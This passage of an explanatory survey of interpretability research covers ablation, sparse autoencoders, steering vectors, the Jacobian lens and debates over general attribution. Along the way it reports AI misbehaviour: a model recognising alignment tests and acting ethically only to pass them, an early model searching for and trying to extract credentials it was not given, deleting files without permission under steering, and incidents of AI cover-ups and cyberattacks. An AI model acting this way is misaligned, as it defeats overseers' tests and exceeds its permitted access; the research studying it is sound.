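Vaintrob expects networks to have special regularities that researchers will discover only by studying real examples. He noted that ARC had not suggested, for instance, which independence assumptions would describe how an image network recognises the texture of a cat's fur.

Hilton replied that he could not fully rebut this. He was comfortable defending the broadest version of the approach, but thought the most specific version was probably too narrow and that ARC had focused on it too much. One reason he gave for seeking a mathematical kind of explanation was that mechanistic interpretability had rarely beaten simpler methods at practical tasks. Vaintrob answered that, if practical success were the measure, Darwin would have deserved no credit until someone used his ideas to breed better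 crops.

Vaintrob later partly changed his mind. In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, he writes that a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson helped him see why the no-coincidence principle matters. A theory combining proofs and statistical arguments now seems reasonable to him, because a full account of why circuits have surprising properties would need both. He still expects any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle to be false or unprovable.

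ARC adopted the matching sampling principle after this exchange, and it now has a clear test, which its methods can fail. But its successes so far have been on random networks, and Vaintrob's doubts were about the structure that networks learn.

David Matolcsi, another former ARC researcher, raises a different problem in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. An explanation has limited room, so something has to select what it includes. Training solves a similar problem for the model by favouring whatever improves performance. But a hidden plan to deceive the developers might not affect performance in training, and the explanation would have to include it while leaving out countless other details that don't affect performance either. Matolcsi doesn't see how any method could make that selection.

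## The view that general attribution is not needed

The Alignment Research Center wants explanations that cover everything a model might do. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to have a similar ambition, and three of its members, Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy and János Kramár, had earlier worked on making knockouts faster. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) set out the team's new view that researchers can make AI safer by understanding one problem at a time, and only as well as that problem requires. They think ambitious reverse-engineering should continue as one bet among several, but that an additional researcher would usually achieve more by working on a concrete safety problem.

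### Starting from a task

In this approach, a researcher first picks a goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from acting differently when they are tested. Since nobody can experiment on future models, the researcher then needs a proxy task, a measurable version of the goal on a current model. The researcher starts with the simplest methods, including prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, and probes, and develops a new method only if these fail. Nanda, Engels and colleagues also allow open-ended exploration driven by curiosity, but they aim to limit it to about two weeks and then look for a task that could confirm what they found.

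Part of their argument is that the alternatives have been disappointing. SAEs still have large reconstruction errors, self-repair makes knockout results hard to interpret, and nobody has made readable models efficient enough to use at the frontier. Current models work through long chains of reasoning and use tools, which makes their behaviour much harder to reverse-engineer than the prediction of a single next token. But they also show behaviour that matters for safety, such as scheming, so researchers can now study it directly.

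The argument also depends on timing. The team wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence arrives in two to five. Someone who expects it much later has less reason to hurry, though the team thinks frequent feedback would speed up research in any case.

### A steering vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector, which works like this:

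1. Run the model on two prompts that differ in whether the situation looks like a test, and save the activations at the same layer.
2. Subtract one set of activations from the other. The result, v, is a direction that roughly represents being tested.
3. Run the alignment tests again, subtracting a multiple of v from the residual stream h, so that the later layers receive h − cv.

When researchers subtracted the vector, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. They did not need to know how the model recognises a test to get this result. Nanda, Engels and colleagues point out that a single pair of prompts gave the best vector, and that SAEs did no better despite years of work on them.

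The experiment still measures an effect as a knockout does, here a difference of roughly 8 percentage points, but it covers only one behaviour, which someone had already noticed. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe the fix as partial, and warn that it is hard to tell whether a change in behaviour comes from lower awareness of the test or from side effects of the intervention. Subtracting random vectors of the same size would be a useful check, much as Elazar and colleagues deleted random directions from BERT.

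### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and mostly judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. The team later concluded that this measure had taught it little about what SAEs could do. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a more practical test, in which they tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

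The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 examples. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get past a model's safety training, such as asking it to play a character. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but only asked, for example, how many words it had. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that did not appear in training.

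The simplest detector was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Another detector used only a few SAE features. The researchers expected the SAE version to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector limited to a few meaningful features is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features together fit them and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstructions had lost relevant information. In an attribution graph,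 such information would end up in the error nodes.

The SAEs did help in one way, by showing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before comparing the detectors. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods can find such flaws too, and that combining SAE probes with other detectors did not consistently beat combinations without SAEs. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is.

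These results are stronger evidence against using SAEs to monitor models than against using them for attribution. Elazar and colleagues showed with BERT that a probe can detect information the model doesn't use. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent and that the probe may instead be combining many other concepts. They made SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it can recall facts about.

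### AxBench and a partial reversal

*AxBench* (2025) tests how well different methods can steer a model. Given an ordinary instruction and a concept such as baseball, the model should follow the instruction while bringing in the concept. GPT-4o then scores the answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept, and the benchmark combines the scores with a harmonic mean:

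overall score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and an answer with any score of zero gets 0. A method therefore gains nothing by forcing baseball into an answer so strongly that the answer stops making sense.

To steer with an SAE, researchers fix one feature at a high value and let the model continue from the altered activation. Steering this way did worse than several simple baselines. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best by a wide margin, ahead of methods that train extra weights, such as LoRA. On a separate concept-detection task, subtracting average activations, much as in the Sonnet 4.5 example, also beat SAEs.

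Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench was unfair to SAEs because it relied on existing feature labels, many of them written by language models, and used the same steering strength for every feature. They instead matched features to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They measured how often each feature was active in each post and scored how well this predicted a tag. After filtering out rare tags and features unlikely to affect the output, they kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each. These features performed almost as well as LoRA, though still not as well as prompting.

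This shows that some features cause what their labels describe, and that bad labels explain part of the earlier failure. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept the best matches, so they tested concepts that the SAE happened to represent well. A general method would also need features for concepts that someone else chose. The success of prompting matters less here, since a prompt can change what a model does without showing which internal parts were responsible.

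### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift, and Lindsey gives two reasons, both related to what newer models can do. The first is that models increasingly reason without writing it down, so people who monitor only the text may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants better tools for monitoring activations directly.

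The second reason is that AI systems have caused incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Someone has to investigate these incidents and explain them publicly. According to Lindsey, the investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context drove the decision. The team also wants to predict how training will affect the alignment of future models, and continues basic research on how models think.

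An investigator who asks what drove a decision is asking for attribution, but needs the causes of only that one action and can choose tools and comparisons to suit it.

### Translating activations into words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so monitoring for unexpected problems requires a more open-ended method. One option is a natural language autoencoder, in which one model, called the activation verbaliser, describes an activation in sentences and a second model reconstructs the activation from the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the two models together, using reinforcement learning to reward accurate reconstruction.

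This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so the verbaliser could add a plausible but false detail if it did not make the reconstruction worse. Even so, the descriptions of three Claude models became more informative during training, and included facts about users, such as their occupation, that the model could infer from context. In a test, AI agents investigating a model trained to misbehave did better with these descriptions than without them. The researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods. Such checks are still necessary because a convincing description may be wrong.

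### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, gives a list of words instead of sentences. It builds on an older technique, the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last. The logit lens works badly in early layers, where the model represents things differently than in the final layer. The Jacobian lens translates the stream into the form it would have at the final layer before applying the unembedding matrix.

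*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes how to calculate the translation. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that shows how a small change in each number of one list affects each number of another. For each layer, the researchers calculated:

J = average of ∂(final stream at position t′) / ∂(stream at this layer and position t)

The average covers 1,000 ordinary prompts, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. It therefore includes effects on words the model might say later, as well as on the next one. To read an activation h, the lens then calculates:

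word scores = softmax(normalised Jh × unembedding matrix)

Averaging separates what an activation represents from how the model happens to use it on one prompt. Suppose researchers push an activation slightly along a direction for Texas and measure how the scores of two words change (the numbers are invented):

| Prompt | Change for "Texas" | Change for "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of the state containing Dallas | 0.9 | 1.5 |
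| A story about a cattle ranch | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Advice for a road trip | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.5 |

From the first prompt alone, the direction would seem to mean "Austin", because the model is using the state to find its capital. On average across prompts, the direction promotes "Texas" more than "Austin".

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. During alignment tests it sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that was otherwise hidden. This resembles the steering result for Sonnet 4.5, but the lens can reveal that the model represents its situation as a possible test without anyone first writing a pair of prompts about testing. In a model trained to write malicious code,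 the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, although the researchers describe extensions for phrases, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. It also misses much of the computation. When the researchers suppressed the representations the lens can read, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

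In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, from a project led by Kola Ayonrinde. The original lens gives every position equal weight, although some contribute very noisy slopes. The new version groups similar activations at each layer, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and combines them using learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor results. It also calculates the slopes using layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique behind relevance patching, and filters out spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the original directly. In Anthropic's tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did.

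### How close the lens comes to attribution

The Jacobian lens meets some of the requirements for a general attribution method. It works on any input and needs no contrast prompts or guess about the mechanism. Once researchers have calculated its matrices, reading an activation takes very little compute.

But the lens's scores measure how strongly an activation would promote a word on average, not how much it contributed to a particular answer. A concept can be present without affecting what the model says next. For example, while Claude counted to five, the lens also showed "thoughts" and "consciousness", which probably had little to do with why the next number was four.

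A researcher still has to change a concept and run the model again to find out how much it contributed. The lens makes this easier because each word has its own direction. Researchers can, for example, swap the strengths of two concepts without changing the rest of the activation. They can use the lens to find possible causes, then intervene to measure how much each one affects a chosen behaviour.

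Dividing all the credit for an answer would be harder. The vocabulary has more words than the stream has dimensions, so many different combinations of word directions add up to the same activation. Researchers can prefer combinations with few words, but the shares would then depend on how few they choose. The parts of the computation that the lens can't read would get no share.

### Whether understanding is possible or worthwhile

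Some critics reject the wider project, including much of what the pragmatists would keep. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in May 2025 that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that no mechanisms simple enough for people to understand could capture their behaviour. They recommended starting from high-level representations and behaviour instead of neurons and circuits. Steering vectors fit this recommendation well because they use a high-level direction without explaining where it comes from.

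In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a professor at Stanford University, replies to this and several other doubts. He argues that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is a good reason to expect experiments on networks to be easier, but it doesn't answer the worry about complexity. People could measure every part of a system precisely and still find that any accurate explanation is too long to use.

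Other sceptics say that engineers can improve AI without understanding it. Potts replies that the discovery of induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of language model. He adds that studying how transformers represent word order helped make transformers handle much longer texts. He counts informal analysis as interpretability, which makes the field's record look better. His examples support studying models in general more than they support attributing behaviour to features.

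Potts finds the objection about safety hardest to answer. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the model's training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit or blamed particular activations. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability for when those tests stop working.

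The Sonnet 4.5 audit soon provided an example of such a failure. The tests had stopped measuring alignment, and changing the model's activations helped reveal the problem. This supports Potts's case for research on model internals, but also the pragmatists' view, since the researchers didn't need a full account of the mechanism.

### Whether practical tasks replace understanding

Critics often object that the pragmatic approach replaces understanding with success on narrow tests. Leo Gao, for instance, defends ambitious interpretability on the grounds that deep understanding would let researchers predict when a safety method will fail. Nanda, Engels and colleagues reply that a task can test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Researchers can also use an explanation to predict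 something new, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people, and then check the prediction.

They accept that optimising for a task can defeat its purpose. For example, a lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by learning to recognise only models that openly plan to lie, and so miss strategic deception. They recommend checking regularly for ways to succeed at the task without achieving the real goal.

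That is easier when researchers know what they are looking for. In the hidden-goal experiment, the organisers could check the answer because they had chosen the goal themselves. Auditors of an ordinary model have no known answer to check against, and finding one problem doesn't show that there are no others. General attribution would help if it could account for nearly all of a model's behaviour, because auditors could then see how much remained unexplained. No existing method does this for a frontier model, so the pragmatists are giving up a possible future benefit for tools they can use now.

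## Does switching a part off show what it does?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aims for general attribution, but it still tests its ideas by changing a model's activations and measuring the result. Most researchers who do want general attribution use the same method. They disagree about how much these experiments show.

Suppose two parts of a model produce the numbers a and b, and the output is min(1, a + b), the smaller of 1 and their sum. On some prompt both numbers are 1, so the output is 1. Setting either number to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 reduces it to 0. Knocking out one part at a time therefore gives each a score of 0, although together they produce the whole output. Real models contain such redundancy. Removing any one of the six Llama neurons for "an" barely mattered, but the group was essential.

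Shapley values avoid this mistake by averaging over the orders in which someone could switch the parts on. If a comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and b then adds nothing. If b comes first, b gets all the credit. Each part's average is ½, and the shares add up to the output. But two other formulas give the same shares:

| Output | Loss without a | Loss without b | Loss without both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
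|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| (a + b) / 2 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| a × b | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | +1 |

The last column takes the output with both parts, subtracts the output with each part alone, and adds the output with neither. It is negative when the parts are redundant and positive when each works only with the other. The Shapley values alone do not show whether removing one part would destroy the output or leave it unchanged.

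### Searching for interactions

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) looks for interactions between the words of a prompt. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately give both "never" and "fails" positive scores. But hiding only "never" changes the model's classification from positive to negative, because the two words are positive only in combination.

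SPEX hides many different sets of words, runs the model on each version, and fits a formula to the results. For min(1, a + b), let s be 1 for a part that is present and −1 for one that is missing. The formula is then:

output = ¾ + ¼sₐ + ¼s_b − ¼sₐs_b

The last term is the interaction, and for a × b it would be +¼. With 100 candidates, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible terms, but usually only a few are large, and these mostly involve fewer than five words. Kang and colleagues rely on this to find the large terms without testing each one. They choose which words to hide using an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover a message from a noisy signal. Their method, SPEX, works on inputs of about 1,000 words, whereas earlier methods could handle about 20. It still needs roughly 20,000 runs for an input of 100 words.

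*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by exploiting a pattern: when a combination of words matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. Decision trees are good at finding such nested patterns, so the researchers trained trees to predict the model's output from which words were hidden, then read the interactions off the trees. The resulting formulas were about 15–25% more faithful to the model than formulas without interactions. The simpler formulas eventually stopped improving with more runs, which suggests that the interactions they left out were real.

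The researchers also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and could remove more heads than with a method that ignored interactions. Testing every neuron would be much harder. Their tests on input words used between 2 and 8 times n × log₂ n runs per prompt for n candidates, or about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 words. By the same rule, testing the 3.84 million neurons in the earlier example would take at least 168 million runs per prompt. Researchers would have to narrow down the candidates first, but if they used gradient estimates, they could discard the parts they are looking for, since the gradients of min(1, a + b) with respect to a and b are both zero at a = b = 1.

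### What to put in a part's place

All these scores also depend on how a researcher switches a part off. Suppose a part outputs 11 for one answer and 9 for another, and a later part uses the difference between this output and 10. Replacing the output with zero makes the difference −10, ten times its normal size. Replacing it with the average, 10, makes the difference 0, which carries no information about the answer. Replacing it with the part's output on a randomly chosen prompt will often favor the wrong answer.

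Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage that switching a part off can do. Deletion removes information that the model was using, and is the only kind that shows what the part contributed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, or a value that makes no sense alongside the model's other activations.

To keep spoofing to a minimum, they use gradient descent to find the constant that does the least harm to the model's predictions on a task. A constant can't carry information about any particular prompt, so this deletes as much as setting the part to zero would. Li and Janson conclude that any additional damage from zeros, averages or random values must come from spoofing. They measured the damage from replacing each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the gift sentences:

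| Replacement | Damage from the best constant, as a share of damage from this method | Rank correlation with results from contrast prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Average over prompts | 33% | 0.83 |
| Value from a random prompt | 18% | 0.83 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.91 |

The shares are for the median part, where nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing did not come from losing information. Apart from zeroing, the methods differ less in their rankings, shown in the last column. The choice among them therefore matters less to a researcher who only wants a list of important parts than to one who wants to know how much each part contributed.

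If a part adds the same useful number on every prompt, the best constant to replace it with is that number, so the part scores zero. That score is correct as a measure of the information the part carries, but not of how much it adds to the output. The method also doesn't help with redundancy, since either part of min(1, a + b) would still seem unnecessary.

The choice of replacement can change a study's conclusions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compares two ways of disrupting prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". One adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, and the other swaps the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum. Fred Zhang and Nanda then restored the original activations of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, to see which layers brought back the right answer. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with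 noise, but the peak was hardly visible with swapped subjects. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, swaps gave the sharper result.

Restoring the layers in groups of five produced a peak 1.75 times as high as restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. Part of what looked like the importance of individual layers was therefore an interaction between them.

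### States the model never enters

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never enters in normal use. When they swapped the names in the gift sentences, the name movers kept their usual pattern and attended to the other name instead. When they added noise, the heads put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads after adding noise recovered only about half of the original logit difference, compared with all of it after a swap, and one head that helps the model detect the repeated name appeared to make the model's answers worse.

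Realistic prompts reduce this problem but don't remove it. If a researcher patches in one head's output from a prompt where Mary is the repeated name, that head will signal "Mary" while others still signal "John". The later layers may never have received such contradictory signals during training, so they may not respond sensibly.

One reply is that models often respond sensibly to such changes, as Claude did when it answered "Sacramento" after researchers replaced its Texas features with California ones. Very few changes will produce a particular new answer that someone predicted in advance, so this result is better evidence of what the features do than a drop in performance, which almost any damage can cause.

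### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found that when they knocked out the name movers in GPT-2, backup heads took over. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the right answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, lowered it less.

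For layers in the middle of the network, these changes together made up for about 70% of what the knockout removed from the answer's score. When the researchers knocked out layer 23 of 32, the size of the contribution they removed explained 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated. The model showed this backup behaviour even though it had been trained without dropout, which had been a common explanation for it. Dropout switches off random parts during training so that the model learns not to rely on any one of them.

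Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect on ordinary text, knocking out single heads in several families of models. They compared how much the right word's logit changed with how much of the head's direct contribution they had removed:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit, and knocking the head out lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the layers after the head overcorrected, and the model did better without the head.

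Perhaps 30% of the effect came from LayerNorm, which divides the stream by a measure of its size before the model calculates the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything that remains. Suppose the right word's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The new logit is (10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. The other 0.19 seems to have been repaired, even though no other part has changed what it adds to the stream.

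Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that "repair" is the wrong word. On their account, later parts counteract the earlier part even when nothing is knocked out, and a knockout removes what they were counteracting. For example, if one layer adds 1.0 to a score and a later layer always subtracts 70% of that, the net contribution is 0.3. Knocking out the first layer lowers the score by only 0.3, which looks like 70% self-repair.

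To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons were responsible for just over half of the preference for the right answer. Instead of just knocking these neurons out, the researchers set them to a series of doses, λ. At λ = 1 the neurons have their normal values, at λ = −1 they have the values from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 they are halfway between. If later parts switch on only when the signal is lost, their contributions should stay flat and then rise. If they oppose it all the time, their contributions should follow a straight line:

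contribution of a later part = own + γλ

With own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5 (invented numbers), a part lowers the right answer's score by 0.3 in the normal model and raises it by 0.7 at λ = −1. A researcher who compared only these two runs would think that a harmful part had started to help.

The researchers tested 81 later parts. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted most of the variation at two held-out doses. In these models, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the effect. On the gift sentences in GPT-2, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

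This is good evidence against the idea of an emergency response, at least on these tasks. But Ahmad and colleagues chose parts whose output weights concern words such as "true" and "false", and studied a single one-word answer, so they can't say how common the pattern is elsewhere. The lines also held only between λ = 1 and λ = −1. Researchers who use zeros, averages or random prompts don't choose the dose, which may differ from prompt to prompt.

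Attribution would be easier if the effects were linear, since a method could then assign the first layer a share of 1.0 and the opposing layer −0.7. We would still have to specify what the 1.0 measures, because removing the first layer changes the score by 0.3. The 1.0 describes what the layer adds in the intact model, but 0.3 is the figure to use for predicting a knockout.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

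If an experiment finds where a model stores a fact, that should be a good place to change the fact. Meng and colleagues used this idea in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Their causal tracing method adds noise to the subject of a prompt until the model loses the answer, then restores the original activations at one place at a time. With "The Space Needle is in the city of", for example, noise might lower the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%, and restoring the activations of certain MLP layers brings much of it back. On average, restoration had the largest effect in early and middle MLP layers at the last word of the subject. Meng and colleagues also developed ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer. Its edits worked best in roughly the same place.

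Earlier work had compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For many facts, tracing effects were strongest in layers well outside the range that researchers usually edit, but edits within that range still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

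These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. They also tried another kind of edit, designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, and tracing predicted its success to some extent. Even so, editing the same early or middle layer for every fact worked better than choosing layers from the tracing results.

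Later editing methods, including MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, still build on the finding that early and middle MLP layers matter for recalling facts, according to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024). This is compatible with the results from GPT-J, because traces can be a useful guide to where to edit on average even if the trace for a particular fact is not. An edit can also override a fact without changing the place that stores it, so neither a successful edit nor a failed prediction about editing proves whether tracing found the right place. Causal tracing also relied on noise and on restoring layers in groups, and both exaggerated the peak in Zhang and Nanda's tests.

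### Relevance and role

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a part's causal relevance from its causal role. A part is relevant if changing it changes the model's behaviour. Its role is the operation it performs, and several roles can be consistent with the same knockout result.

Neuroscientists have met this problem with zebra finches. If they temporarily silence a certain brain region, a bird's singing is disrupted at once. If they destroy the region permanently, the bird sings badly for a while and then recovers, so the region can't be essential for song. The sudden silencing disrupted singing because it disturbed other regions that receive signals from the silenced one. A language model's weights stay fixed during a knockout, so it can't recover as the bird does. Every knockout is therefore like the sudden silencing and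 can mislead in the same way.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed that an experiment can measure a part's relevance accurately and reveal almost nothing about its role. They simulated the chip from an early games console and disabled its transistors one at a time while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling some transistors stopped only one of the games. These transistors did simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that the game happened to depend on. By the usual logic of lesion studies, those that stopped only Donkey Kong would be called "Donkey Kong transistors".

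More informative experiments start from rival accounts of what a part does. In one that Hu and colleagues describe, a mouse had to remember a planned movement during a short wait, and both sides of its motor cortex were active. Each side might have sustained its activity on its own, or the two might have supported each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, the activity did not return before the wait ended. This showed that either side could hold the plan and restore the other. Wang and colleagues reasoned similarly when they changed names and positions separately in GPT-2.

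### A feature with two effects

Anthropic met the same problem in Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model. The model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, describes an early version that was asked to fix a bug and submit the result with a digital signature, but didn't have the necessary credentials. After the user objected that it had managed before, the model searched the computer for credentials and tried to extract them from another program's memory. While it did this, a feature that the researchers had labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active.

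If this feature is a warning, suppressing it should make the model more reckless. If it drives the risky behaviour, amplifying it should do so. Neither happened:

| Change to the feature | Searches for credentials | What Claude did instead |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | Fewer | Worked on the task by ordinary means |
| Amplified | Fewer | Often refused, calling the task unsafe |

The researchers think the feature represents both the idea of a risky action and the fact that it is bad. On this account, the model doesn't consider the action without the feature, and refuses when the feature is very active because the action's badness outweighs the idea of doing it. In some other situations, moderate amplification made misbehaviour more common and stronger amplification made it rarer, as this account would predict. The emotion directions most similar to the feature were "hateful", "disgusted" and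 "enraged", but the similarity was weak (a cosine similarity of 0.13).

A knockout alone would have correctly shown that the search for credentials depended on this feature, but it would also have wrongly suggested that strengthening the feature would increase searching. A single attribution share cannot describe a feature whose effect changes direction, so a general method would need to report how the effect varies with the feature's strength.

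Other internal directions affected the model's caution more simply. Pushing the activations towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made Claude deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Pushing them towards "cautious" or "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during later stages of training, so scores from one version of a model may be wrong for the next.

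### Tests that could settle the question

Researchers could test whether knockouts support general attribution by checking whether the results of some knockouts predict the results of others. They would score a model's features using one set of experiments, then predict the effects of removing new combinations, weakening features instead of removing them, and using different replacement values. Separate scores for each part would fail this test wherever parts are redundant, but a formula that includes interactions between parts might pass. If a manageable number of terms predicted most of the results in a large model, compute would be the main remaining obstacle. If each replacement value needed its own formula, the scores would describe the experiments more than the model.

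Researchers can test whether they have found the right roles only on a model whose mechanism is already known. One team could build larger versions of the tiny transformers on which Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, and include redundant parts, parts that oppose each other, and features whose effects change direction. A second team, given only the finished model, would have to say what each part computes and predict which later activations an intervention would change. If the second team failed, researchers would have little reason to trust the same methods on Claude.

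## Is there one correct explanation of a behaviour?

Even perfect experiments could leave several explanations that fit the results equally well. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine its value. If we can only observe that x + y = 10, we can't determine x or y, however often we measure the sum. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to interpretability, where an explanation is non-identifiable if an incompatible explanation of the same behaviour passes the same tests. This would be a serious problem for general feature attribution, because a feature could deserve much of the credit for an answer under one explanation and none under another.

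### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can list all the possible explanations of a language model, so Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search nearly all of their possible explanations. One network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. It learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

The researchers ran every possible circuit in this network on its own and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that matched its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 sets of labels each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A match between steps and neurons passed if swapping activations between inputs changed the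 output as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had matches that passed, 159 in total.

In another network of the same size, the researchers tried 56 logical formulas for XOR, and four passed, so the tests ruled out most algorithms but couldn't identify a single one. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations. The same may be true of language models, since they use the same parts for many tasks.

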